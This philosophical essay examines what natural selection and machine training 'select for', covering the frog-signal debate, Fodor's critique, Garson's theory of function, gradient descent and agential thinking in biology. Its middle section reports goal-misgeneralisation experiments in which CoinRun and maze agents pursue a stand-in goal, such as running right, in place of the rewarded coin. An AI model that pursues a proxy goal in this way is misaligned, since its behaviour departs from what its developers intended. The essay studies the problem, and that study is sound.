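The question matters most to philosophers who think that what a signal in the brain represents depends on its function. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its signal means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing". In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that if every fly in a frog's surroundings were a small, dark, moving thing, and every such thing were a fly, selection would give no reason to prefer one description to the other.

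Sober's distinction rules out one candidate fairly easily. A frog would have gained just as much from an equally nutritious beetle of the same size and colour, so being a fly in the zoological sense is like being green in the toy. The other two candidates both made a difference, because being small, dark and moving set off the detector, and being food nourished the frog.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses antelopes to illustrate this second difficulty. A change in their haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and became healthier. Each step helped the new haemoglobin to spread, so there was selection for each of them. Experiments that separate causes from what merely accompanies them can't pick out one step as the function, because every step is a cause.

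Millikan argues that the signal means "frog food". She looks at the system that controls the tongue, which uses the signal, and asks what had to be present for that system to feed the frog's ancestors in the usual way. Neander argues that the signal means "small, dark, moving thing", because a frog's eyes don't react to nutritional value and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. On her view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet isn't making a mistake, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at its own leg is.

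Both answers face objections. Critics of Millikan point out that an infected fly would not have helped a frog, nor would a healthy fly with a crow beside it, so her theory seems to make the signal mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". She replies that the frog's eyes pick up nothing that carries information about infections or crows. Neander's theory has to treat many useless snaps as successes. Others have proposed combining the two answers ("small, dark, moving frog food") or returning to "fly", arguing that flies are the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together. Daniel Dennett thinks it is harmless if there is no single right answer, and Bergman (2021) compares the frog's case to ordinary vagueness.

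Everyone in this dispute can agree that the detector responded to small, dark, moving things, that these were often food, and that the food kept frogs alive. They mostly disagree about which part of that history fixes what the signal represents. Someone who only wants to know what there was selection for can answer that there was selection for responding to such things and, through that, for getting food.

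The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the difference would be visible in behaviour. Creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that makes them enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. The mutation spreads only because the climb takes them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state represents the absence of predators. But if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would walk eagerly towards it. Millikan accepts this and replies that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Whoever is right about representation, knowing that there was selection for avoiding predators would not help predict how the kimu respond to the flag.

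### Does selection need a mind to choose?

Fodor came to think the problem went much deeper than the frog case. He set out the argument for general readers in "Why Pigs Don't Have Wings", published in the *London Review of Books* in 2007, and expanded it with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They accepted that living things share common ancestors but rejected natural selection as a theory of how species change.

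Their argument starts from the way "select for" separates properties that always occur together. "Thinks" does something similar. Bob can think that the morning star is bright without thinking that the evening star is, although both are Venus. It is easy to see how a mind can draw such a distinction, and harder to see how births and deaths could. Sober reconstructs the argument in four premises, which apply to hearts as follows:

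1. If there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, then certain "what if" statements (counterfactuals) are true. For example, if the two had come apart, pumping would have spread and thumping would not.
2. Such statements can be true only if natural selection is an agent with a mind or there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too much on circumstances. Being big is better for some animals, and being small is better for others.

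It would follow that hearts were never selected for pumping rather than for thumping. The same would go for any two traits that always occur together.

Sober accepts the first and third premises. He replies to the second that "selection for" is about causes, and that distinguishing causes doesn't require a mind. The toy has no mind, yet it sorts balls by size and not by colour. Fodor had discussed a version with round red marbles and a filter with round holes, and had conceded that the filter's structure determines which property it sorts for. If a filter's structure can determine this without a mind or a general law, so can a predator's eyesight.

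Sober challenges the fourth premise with Fisher's argument about sex ratios, which implies that under certain conditions there will be selection for producing daughters whenever males outnumber females. This generalisation holds for any population that meets the conditions, including imaginary ones, so it supports "what if" statements. Some philosophers would not call it a law, because it is a mathematical truth. If they are right, the second premise is false, because something other than a law can support such statements.

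Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that real laws of evolution, unlike the law of gravity, would have to treat every kind of creature and environment separately. They may be right that no single law covers both giraffes' necks and spiders' webs, but that matters little to the argument if the causes in each case are enough to distinguish the trait that was selected for from those that came with it.

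The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher took Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's book to deny that there is any fact about which of two linked traits causes reproductive success. They objected that this would rule out separating causes from correlations anywhere in science. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini called that view preposterous and said they had never held it. They accepted that scientists can test linked traits separately, just as someone can try whisky and ice separately to learn which is making him drunk. But they argued that natural selection can't run experiments or look inside an animal, so it can respond only to correlations, and linked traits are equally correlated with success.

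Godfrey-Smith's *It Got Eaten* gives what seems to be the decisive answer to how selection could distinguish between traits that always occur together. In a hypothetical species, an animal's outer colour always goes with the colour of some internal part, and predators spot and eat the animals whose outer colour is conspicuous. The outer colour contributes to each death, and the inner colour does not. Natural selection consists of many such deaths, so it needs no further stage to identify which colour was responsible. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini complained that biologists treat selection as an agent, but their question of how it could tell the traits apart makes sense only if it is one.

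Another objection is that if "there was selection for pumping" just means that pumping caused reproductive success, then citing selection doesn't explain that success. This is true, but biologists usually cite selection to explain why hearts are common now. Their explanation, that pumping helped earlier animals reproduce, could have been false, since hearts might have spread by luck or because they came with another trait that was selected for.

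### A coin that was always on the right

Machine training raises the same problem, but researchers can rerun the training. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was somewhere else.

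The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but behaves as if it were pursuing something other than what earned the reward. (It differs from exploiting a flaw in the reward, because these agents scored badly on the reward.)

How often an agent gets the coin can be a misleading measure. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that only made random rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

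The agents might have learned to move right, or to head for the wall beside which the coin had always been. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The system also included a "critic", which learns to predict future reward. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and in a test with 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So two parts of one system, trained on the same rewards, came to depend on different features of the game.

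In another experiment, the researchers trained the agents in mazes where the reward was at a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents went to the gem in 89% of the cases where the red line was not in the way. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well during training, so no one could have predicted from the rewards alone which one the agents would follow.

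A few training levels in which the coin is not at the end can change what agents learn to pursue. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

More recent work shows that a few such levels are not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small maze games for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training levels, and finding it is worth 1 point. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, while a perfect mouse averages 1. If training stops improving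 the mouse once its score is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can end with either mouse. In the experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour in two of the games until the true goal and its stand-in differed in about 10% of the levels. In the third game, 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also added a second program that looks for levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If a mouse ignores the cheese, it gets more practice on levels where the cheese is not in the corner. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. But in a game about collecting keys to open chests, one version did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible score from the agent's own past results, which were a poor guide on the levels that mattered. The method also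 can't help if no available level separates the goals, unless the program can create some that do.

### What did training select for?

In CoinRun, the reward code answers part of the question. Agents got the reward for touching the coin, and an agent that reached the end of a level with no coin there would have got nothing. Reaching the end therefore only came with what was selected for, like being green. But moving right was how the agents got to the coin, so it resembles the antelopes' extra oxygen, an early step in a chain that led to success. Training reinforced moving right because it led to the coin, and touching the coin because that triggered the reward.

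The rest depends on what the agents did during training. If their movements never depended on where they saw the coin, then steering by the coin can't have earned them any reward, just as frogs can't have benefited from a sensitivity to nutrition that they lacked. The code would have rewarded an agent for finding a coin in the middle of a level, but no training level had a coin there, so this never affected the agents' weights.

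"Training selected for touching the coin" is therefore true as a statement about what caused the reward, but it doesn't imply that the agent will look for coins. An agent that steered by the coin and one that just moved right could have earned the same rewards. Which one training produces depends on factors such as the network's design and which cue is easier to learn. Finding out requires testing the agent with the coin moved.

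Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought artificial selection is easier to interpret because we can ask the breeder which trait was wanted. The breeder's answer is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle which trait was selected for. Suppose a breeder wants hens that lay well and picks those with the reddest combs, believing that these are the best layers. The breeder is selecting for red combs, despite hoping for better layers. In *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes the related point that breeding is a special case of ordinary selection, in which human tastes affect survival as predators' tastes do elsewhere.

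Engineers' intentions explain why they wrote the reward code and chose the training levels, but once those are fixed, the intentions have no further effect on what training selects for. Suppose one engineer wants an agent that collects coins, and another wants an agent that runs to the right and uses the coin only to mark the finish. If they use the same reward code, levels and random seed, they will get identical agents with identical histories of reinforcement. If someone then moves the coin and the agents still run to the right, the first engineer will think that training has failed and the second will be satisfied.

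## Whether training gives parts of a network functions

Researchers who study trained networks often describe a unit or circuit as being "for" something, such as detecting curves. On the causal-role theory, this is true if the part contributes to something the network can do. The selected-effects theory is stricter, and its traditional version limits functions to things that reproduce. A network's weights don't reproduce, so they can have selected-effects functions only if that requirement is dropped.

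### Lasting longer than a rival

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that parts of a network can gain functions through training. He defines a trait's function as whatever it did that caused it to be copied more than its rivals in a population, or to outlast them.

His main example comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. Normally, about 80% of the cells in a kitten's visual cortex respond to either eye. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel covered one eye of newborn kittens for a few months, and afterward most of these cells responded only to the eye that had stayed open, even with the cover off. Disuse alone can't explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept roughly the normal number of cells that respond to either eye. The active synapses (connections between nerve cells) from the open eye must somehow have driven out those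 from the covered eye. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, describes one hypothesis, that synapses compete for a scarce substance made by the receiving cell, which they need to survive.

Garson concludes that a surviving synapse has the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, because that is why it survived. He argues that anyone who accepts the selected-effects theory should accept this too. The theory's usual advantages, such as allowing for malfunction, apply equally to synapses, so he thinks it is arbitrary to require copying.

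Millikan does require copying, but she can still give the synapse a function. She distinguishes direct functions, which a thing has because selection favoured its ancestors, from derived functions, which it gets from whatever produced it. Suppose a chameleon's skin takes on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The pattern has no ancestors, but the skin mechanism that made it was selected for hiding chameleons by making patterns. The new pattern therefore has the derived function of hiding the chameleon. Similarly, a synapse could derive its function from a brain mechanism that evolved to adjust synapses.

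Garson accepts that derived functions exist but thinks they are often hard to identify. For example, part of the brain responds to written words, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced an area for it. The mechanism that built this area might be for recognising shapes, for communicating or for tracking correlations of any kind, and each possibility would give the area a different derived function.

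### Rocks on a beach

If outlasting rivals is enough to give a trait a function, then the hardness of rocks might have one. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones, but nobody thinks a rock's hardness has a function. Garson replies that scattered rocks aren't a population, because the survival of one makes no difference to the survival of another.

The philosopher Karen Neander suggested a harder case, in which the rocks lie in a pile and the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson answers with a measure called linkage, the number of pairs that affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. In a triangular pile of ten rocks, with rows of four, three, two and one, 18 of the 45 pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. Synapses competing for a single place on a muscle fibre have a linkage of nearly 1, because if one succeeds, all the others fail.

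Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends Millikan with the example of a smaller pile, in which three rocks all touch and so have a linkage of 1. Rocks that a machine shakes together in a box, an example from Conley, also have a linkage of roughly 1. Roloff also argues that Garson has no good way to say where a population of neurons ends, because neurons depend on the animal's survival and so compete indirectly with the animal's rivals too.

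These objections seem to defeat linkage as a test, but a defender of Garson could drop the test and keep the main idea. Roloff's deeper argument is that copying can spread a trait through a population, whereas survival can only explain why one individual is still there, along with nearly all its properties. Roloff therefore thinks that functions gained by survival are at best a marginal case. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that such functions explain nothing. What a synapse did is a large part of why a cell in the kitten's cortex still has that synapse and not the other one.

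### Does gradient descent select?

Garson counts only some kinds of learning as selection. Under Hebb's rule, a connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to activate the other. Garson holds that this alone can at most amplify existing functions, not create new ones, because a connection can grow stronger without outlasting any other.

Garson's theory is about biology and leaves out artefacts, so applying it to machine training is an extension. Gradient descent resembles Hebb's rule in that it adjusts all the weights together, and nothing has to disappear for a weight to grow. Suppose a tiny network's output is a + 2b and the correct output is 5. With the loss (a + 2b − 5)² and both weights starting at 0, small steps increase both weights towards a = 1 and b = 2, without removing either.

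But the weights do affect each other. If an engineer holds b at 0, a rises to 5. When both can change, b removes most of the error, and a stops at 1 because there is no error left to correct. The error is rather like the scarce substance that synapses may compete for.

The resemblance to the kittens is closer if the engineer also penalises large weights, a common way to make a network simpler. Let the loss be

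(a + 2b − 5)² + 0.4(|a| + |b|).

Now a rises to about 0.9 and then falls to 0, while b climbs to 2.45. If b had been held at 0, a would have ended at 4.8. So a disappears because of competition from b, as the covered eye's synapses did because of competition. If Garson is right about the kittens, b seems to have the function of producing the correct output.

Without the penalty, it is less clear whether training gives parts of a network functions. Gradient descent changes a weight according to how the change would affect the loss, whereas Hebb's rule strengthens connections between units that are active together, whether or not this helps. Under gradient descent, therefore, a weight's effects help to explain its value. But the alternatives that gradient descent rules out never exist, because the program calculates that a slightly lower weight would increase the loss without building a network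 that has one.

The mutation scheme that Whitelam and colleagues studied builds alternative networks, and the old and new networks compete for a single place. Yet its average path can match that of gradient descent. It would be odd if a circuit had a function when the program found it by trying alternatives, but an identical circuit had none when the program found it by calculating the slope. This objection isn't decisive, because anyone who denies that Swampman's heart has a function already accepts that identical parts can differ in function. But it suggests that a part's function depends on whether its effects explain its presence, and parts produced by gradient descent meet that condition.

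### When answers or whole models compete

Some kinds of reinforcement learning involve clearer competition. A program may have a model answer the same question several times and compare the scores. Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, and the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the program reinforces the right answer by 0.75 and discourages each wrong one by 0.25. If all four had been right, each would have scored the average, and the program would have reinforced none. How much the program reinforces an answer therefore depends on the other answers' scores. The probabilities of all possible answers must also add up to 1, so one can become more likely only if others become less likely.

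This fits Garson's theory well, since he counts trial-and-error learning as selection. But the competition here is between the model's tendencies to give certain answers, so a circuit inside the model gets a function only if it helped produce the answers that won.

Engineers also choose among whole models. They may train five, test them on arithmetic, release the best and delete the rest. They keep the best model whole, which is Roloff's point about individuals. If it also happens to be good at rhyming in French, the engineers still selected it for its arithmetic, and the rhyming only came with it. To show that a circuit gained a function from the test, someone would have to show that it helped the model score best.

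A company that releases a model also copies it, perhaps onto thousands of machines. These are copies in Millikan's sense, because if the original's weights had been different, the copies' weights would have been different in the same way. If the company makes more copies of one model than of competing models because a certain circuit in it does arithmetic well, that circuit could have a direct function in later copies, even on her stricter theory.

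### Functions that reach outside the text

Philosophers have mostly discussed functions in language models to work out whether a model's internal states represent anything. If a state has the function of carrying information about Paris, it can misrepresent Paris. Without some such standard of correctness, the state merely correlates with things. It is difficult to show that a state has such a function because pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, only rewards predicting text.

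*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that some network states represent the world. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for this. The state must have a causal connection to what it represents that carries information about it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Text can supply the connection because people who live in the world wrote it. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly.

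Their main argument for the second condition concerns preference tuning, a later stage of training. People compare a model's answers, partly on whether they are true, and the training program makes the preferred kind more likely. Success then depends on the facts, so states that persist because they help the model give true answers acquire the function of tracking those facts. Attaching the model to a robot that moves among real cups and tables adds no such function without further training, because the robot's successes and failures don't change the model's weights.

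Whether this argument works depends on what the people comparing answers respond to. If they check answers against reliable sources, they approve of answers because they are true, but if they go by how an answer sounds, they approve of whatever sounds true, even when it is false. A company's instruction to reward honest answers doesn't show which of these they did.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. Each situation has many possible descriptions, so tracking the situation can be more efficient for a model than memorising the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it developed internal states that match the position of the pieces. When researchers altered one of these states,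 as if a piece had changed sides, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position.

This shows that the network uses the states. It is less clear that their function is to track a board, because the list of moves completely determines the position. A state that tracks the pieces also tracks a complicated fact about the list, and no game in the training data could separate the two. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) raises a similar worry about colour. Language models respond to colour words such as "violet" and "turquoise" with patterns of activity whose similarities partly mirror those of the colours. Williams points out that this match could be a coincidence, or the patterns could match something in language that in turn matches the colours. The match can ground a representation only if it helps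 explain the model's success at some task. For a model that deals only in text, it is hard to say what task would involve the colours themselves.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein identify the function of a configuration of weights with the part it plays in lowering the loss. Ordinary gradient descent can meet this modest requirement. But the loss in pre-training measures how well a model predicts text, so we need a further argument to show that the function concerns the world.

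In a 2026 summary of their position, Coelho Mollo and Millière say the second condition requires that a state's information helped the system to persist or reproduce. Taken strictly, this is hard for language models to meet. When a model gives a bad answer in training, the training program changes the model's weights but does not delete the model. The condition is much easier to meet if it concerns the survival of the internal state rather than the whole model, and the argument from preference tuning seems to need only this version.

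### Functions from the people who use a model

A corkscrew is for opening bottles because people make and use it for that, whatever its history of selection. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes a similar account of AI systems. If people design, deploy or use a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its "deployment function", even if its training only involved predicting text. If a part of the chatbot contributes to this, the part's function is whatever it does to contribute.

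One objection, which the abstract attributes to Hurshman (2024), is that engineers can't intend a part to do something if they don't know the part exists. The reply uses the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so the minerals had the function of forming the plates.

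This is a good reply, and the account suits engineers who want to know whether a model will do its present job. The account has more trouble with parts that have never worked. A malformed heart is for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, but if a circuit has never contributed to correct answers, it is unclear what would make that its function. Functions on this account can also change while the model stays the same. If a company withdraws a chatbot from its help desk and a novelist starts using it to invent plausible falsehoods, the same circuits acquire new functions.

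### A fluent false answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it replies in a confident, well-written sentence that the capital is Sydney. The answer is false, since the capital is Canberra, but whether any part of the model has failed to perform its function depends on what gives a part its function.

| Source of the function | What the relevant parts are for | Have they failed? |
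|---|---|---|
| Lowering the loss on text, as Goldstein and Levinstein propose | Predicting likely words | Not if "Sydney" was a likely word in that context |
| Preference tuning by people who check facts | Giving true answers | Yes |
| Preference tuning by people who go by impressions | Giving convincing answers | Not if the answer is convincing |
| Deployment in a reference service | Giving users correct facts | Yes |
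| Use by someone writing wrong options for a quiz | Producing plausible errors | No |

If Garson's theory is right and a model's training involved no selection, the model's parts have no selected-effect functions to fail at. Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, hold that a model that often makes things up can still have states whose function is to track facts.

Calling the answer a malfunction can also wrongly suggest that something inside the model is broken. Suppose the chatbot names the wrong prime minister because an election took place after its training ended. The circuit that supplies the name may be working exactly as it did when training favoured it. On Millikan's view, when a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, its signal is likewise false although nothing is wrong with the frog.

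## Treating organisms, or evolution itself, as agents

Biologists who know what a trait is for often describe the whole animal as if it had reasons. They may say that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them, or that worker honeybees eat each other's eggs because they want the hive to raise the queen's offspring instead. Okasha, who gives both examples, points out that the bee doesn't really want anything. "Want" here refers to the evolutionary function of egg-eating, while the immediate cause is hormonal.

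Godfrey-Smith called this habit "agential thinking". *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) defines it as modelling an entity or process "as making a choice in order to achieve a goal".

Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* divides agential thinking into two types. Type 1 treats a product of evolution, usually an organism, as an agent pursuing fitness. Type 2 treats the process of natural selection itself as the agent, often under the name of Mother Nature, who keeps the useful traits and throws out the rest. Okasha thinks type 1 is often useful and type 2 generally isn't.

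He objects to type 2 because it gives people the wrong idea of how selection works. Interviewed on the Big Biology podcast episode *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, he says Darwin was too relaxed about describing selection as "daily and hourly scrutinizing" the world for improvements. People who picture a careful chooser tend to treat the simplest kind of selection, in which average fitness rises to a peak, as normal, and to overlook cases like the cooperators and defectors.

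Type 1 has an advantage over talk of functions because it attributes a goal to the whole organism rather than a function to each trait. Saying that a meerkat is trying to survive and reproduce implies that its eyesight, digestion and alarm calls all serve the same end, which is informative because it could be false.

### Unity of purpose

Okasha calls this requirement unity of purpose. An organism has it if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. He takes the idea from human agency. We can explain people's actions by their goals only if the goals roughly fit together and the actions tend to further them. If someone's goals conflict badly enough, we can no longer say what they are trying to do.

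Unity of purpose partly breaks down in some organisms:

- In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have an X chromosome with genes that kill sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer working sperm, but the variant spreads because all the surviving sperm carry it.
- In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing structures) stop the plant from making pollen, although it may still grow the stamens that pollen comes from. Plants inherit these genes only from the mother, so pollen is a dead end for them.
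- An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, and the fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle.

Most of the fly's traits help it reproduce, and most of the ant's help it survive, but sperm-killing and grass-climbing do the opposite. Okasha also imagines a mouse gene that makes a mother kill any pup without a copy of it. The gene could spread, and biologists could explain why, but not in terms of what the mouse wants, because the killing leaves her with fewer surviving offspring.

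Such conflicts are usually limited, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them. For example, the process that makes eggs and sperm normally gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. Okasha argues that this is why biologists can usually treat an organism as an agent.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's book, Wilson objects that Okasha's condition for treating an organism as an agent, that its traits evolved for its fitness, is either too strict or too loose. If every trait has to meet the condition, probably no organism qualifies, since biologists have found conflict between genes in almost every group they have checked. If some disunity is allowed, one can always describe the organism as an agent despite such conflict. For example, Wilson suggests, one could say that a plant has decided to "put up with" male sterility.

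Okasha accepts that unity is a matter of degree. Wilson seems right that the condition can't sort organisms neatly into agents and non-agents, but it can still help with particular traits. A biologist can ask whether all the genes that affect a trait reach the next generation by the same route. For a bird's migration they mostly do, so it is reasonably safe to ask what the bird gains from flying south. A plant's interests may not explain its pollen production, because the genes that affect it don't all take the same route.

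### Darwinian paranoia

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith described the agential view of evolution as "something of a trap". He borrowed the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" from Richard Francis for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. He thinks that talk of agendas triggers the powerful mental tools people have for dealing with other people, and that these tools are then hard to stop using. A plain list of causes then feels like an incomplete explanation. He prefers to ask what would happen if a certain mutation appeared in a certain population.

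Good evidence shows that people see agents too readily. Veit describes a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a larger shape. The viewers attributed intentions to the shapes. But this evidence doesn't show that the tendency leads biologists, who know that genes and bees don't make plans, to make mistakes.

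Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, reviewed Godfrey-Smith's book, and Dennett defended agential talk. He uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it has sensible beliefs and desires. He thinks this works for people, computers and evolution, and he sees no need for a sharp line between real agents and things that are merely useful to treat as agents. He also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith used agential language himself when he wrote that larger organisms "suppressed" the evolutionary activities of their cells. His main complaint was that he had expected many examples of biologists whom agential talk had led into fruitless research, and the book contained none.

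Veit tries to supply some. His main example is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, whose cells normally float separately in broth. Mutants that make a kind of glue stick together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then arise that live in the mat without making glue. Biologists call them cheats, because they multiply at the others' expense until the mat collapses. In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the cheats could also help the group survive, since they can leave a doomed mat and start a new one. In a later experiment, groups whose life cycle included cheats had higher fitness than groups from which the experimenters removed them.

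Veit argues that the word "cheat" made this idea harder to think of, because it suggests a problem to solve. The biologist Corina Tarnita recommends "producers" and "non-producers" instead. She cites another bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, in which a strain that could make spores only by exploiting others later mutated into one that did well alone.

This is fairly weak evidence against agential thinking. Rainey and Kerr proposed the new role for these cells in a paper with "cheats" in its title, so the word didn't stop them from having the idea. Veit himself allows that the mistake may have been calling the cells cheats rather than thinking of them as agents. Tarnita's words still seem better, since they describe what the cells do without implying that it is bad for the group.

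Veit also worries that agential thinking brings back essentialism, by which he means treating evolution as a story about special entities that persist beneath superficial change. If a goal takes a thousand generations to reach, whatever is pursuing it has to last that long, at least through copies of itself. People who think in terms of goals may therefore assume that evolution requires long-lasting agents, such as genes, when it requires only new individuals that resemble earlier ones.

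Dennett also applies the intentional stance to Mother Nature, but his case here is weaker. In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, von Bülow (2014) objects that Mother Nature's "beliefs" add nothing to the explanation, because she simply does whatever she "desires". A person's beliefs do matter. Someone who wants milk may walk to a closed shop because they believe it is open, and we couldn't predict this from the desire alone. In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, Veit (2021) names the philosopher Hannah Rubin among those who still defend type 2 thinking, which treats evolution itself as an agent.

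### Animals that hold back for the good of the group

The history of ecology offers a better example than Dennett's of how treating evolution as an agent can mislead. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals limit their own breeding so that the group doesn't exhaust its food. He thought that mass gatherings, such as the evening flocks of starlings, let animals gauge their numbers and breed less when there were too many. A sensible manager would run a fishery in much the same way. In his account, groups that didn't limit their breeding would starve, and the groups that did would survive.

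The difficulty is what happens inside a group. Suppose that 90% of the pairs hold back and raise two surviving young each, while the others raise three, and that offspring breed as their parents did. In one generation the unrestrained share rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 3)/(0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2) = 0.3/2.1,

or about 14%. By the sixth generation it is over half. To prevent this, unrestrained groups would have to starve within a few generations. Restrained groups would also have to keep out migrants, because a single unrestrained newcomer could start the process again.

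The ornithologist David Lack argued that birds lay about the number of eggs that produces the most surviving young. A pair that hatches more chicks than it can feed may raise fewer, so a small clutch can be best for the parents even if it does nothing for the flock. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the biologist George Williams distinguished group adaptations, which evolved because they help groups, from benefits that groups get as a side effect. For example, a herd of deer may be hard to catch only because each deer runs fast to save itself.

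It is debatable how much of Wynne-Edwards's error came from agential thinking. He proposed a mechanism, selection between groups, that could work under the right conditions. But if someone asks what would be sensible for the whole population, restraint seems the obvious answer, and they can easily overlook what happens to a bird that doesn't hold back. Thinking of each bird as an agent draws attention to that question. By Okasha's condition, an ordinary flock isn't much like an agent, because one member can gain at the others' expense. So this case counts against reasoning as if nature planned for the whole population, but it also shows that treating individual organisms as agents can correct a mistake.

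In the 1970s Michael Wade tested selection between groups in the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. He started each group with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. In one treatment he founded the next groups from those with the fewest adults, and in another from those with the most. In a control treatment, every group founded one new group. Wade reported in 1976 that group size responded within three or four rounds, and that the selected groups at times differed from the controls by over 200%.

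Wade attributed the differences in group size among his beetles partly to changes in cannibalism, but also to changes in fecundity (how many eggs they laid), development time and body weight. One popular version of the story leaves out fecundity and says that the beetles he selected for low numbers ate each other's young rather than breeding less. Wade chose groups by counting adults, so any way of having few adults would have met his criterion, including ways that no manager would have planned.

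Over nine rounds, the average size of the control groups fell from over 200 adults to about 50, although Wade wasn't selecting for small groups. He attributed the fall to selection among individuals within each group. A naturalist who came across one of these small groups might easily have attributed its size to restraint instead.

### Are organisms literally agents?

Some biologists and philosophers use "agent" literally rather than as a metaphor. In the podcast, Okasha distinguishes four senses of the word. A minimal agent does things, as a rat does when it moves its own paw but not when a scientist moves it. An intelligent agent, in the sense common in AI, senses its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour, so even a thermostat may count. A rational agent, in the economist's sense, makes consistent choices. An intentional agent acts on a mental representation of a goal. A bacterium that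 swims towards oxygen is an agent in at least the first two senses, but Okasha doubts that it is an intentional one.

The philosopher Denis Walsh argued in a 2015 book that organisms really are agents and that evolutionary theory has neglected this. In 2022, Walsh, Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek argued that an agency perspective could fill gaps in current explanations. They discussed phenotypic plasticity, in which the same genes produce different features in different conditions, such as broader leaves in shade. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé go further in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024), arguing that there is no life without agency because even life's basic processes are things the organism does.

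In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) reply that this perspective is theoretically unsound and that current biology doesn't support it. They say its proponents claim that neither mechanisms in the body nor adaptation by natural selection can explain agency. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball agrees that this would be a bold claim needing strong proof, but says that DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism is aimed too broadly.

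Ball has a point, because someone can call a bacterium an agent without denying that chemistry explains how it swims. But this weaker claim is less interesting. Biologists already study how plants respond to shade, and call it plasticity. Okasha thinks it is fair to complain that some projects use "agency" as a grander name for the same thing. He also doubts that agency is a trait in its own right, partly because it is hard to say what would give one organism more of it than another.

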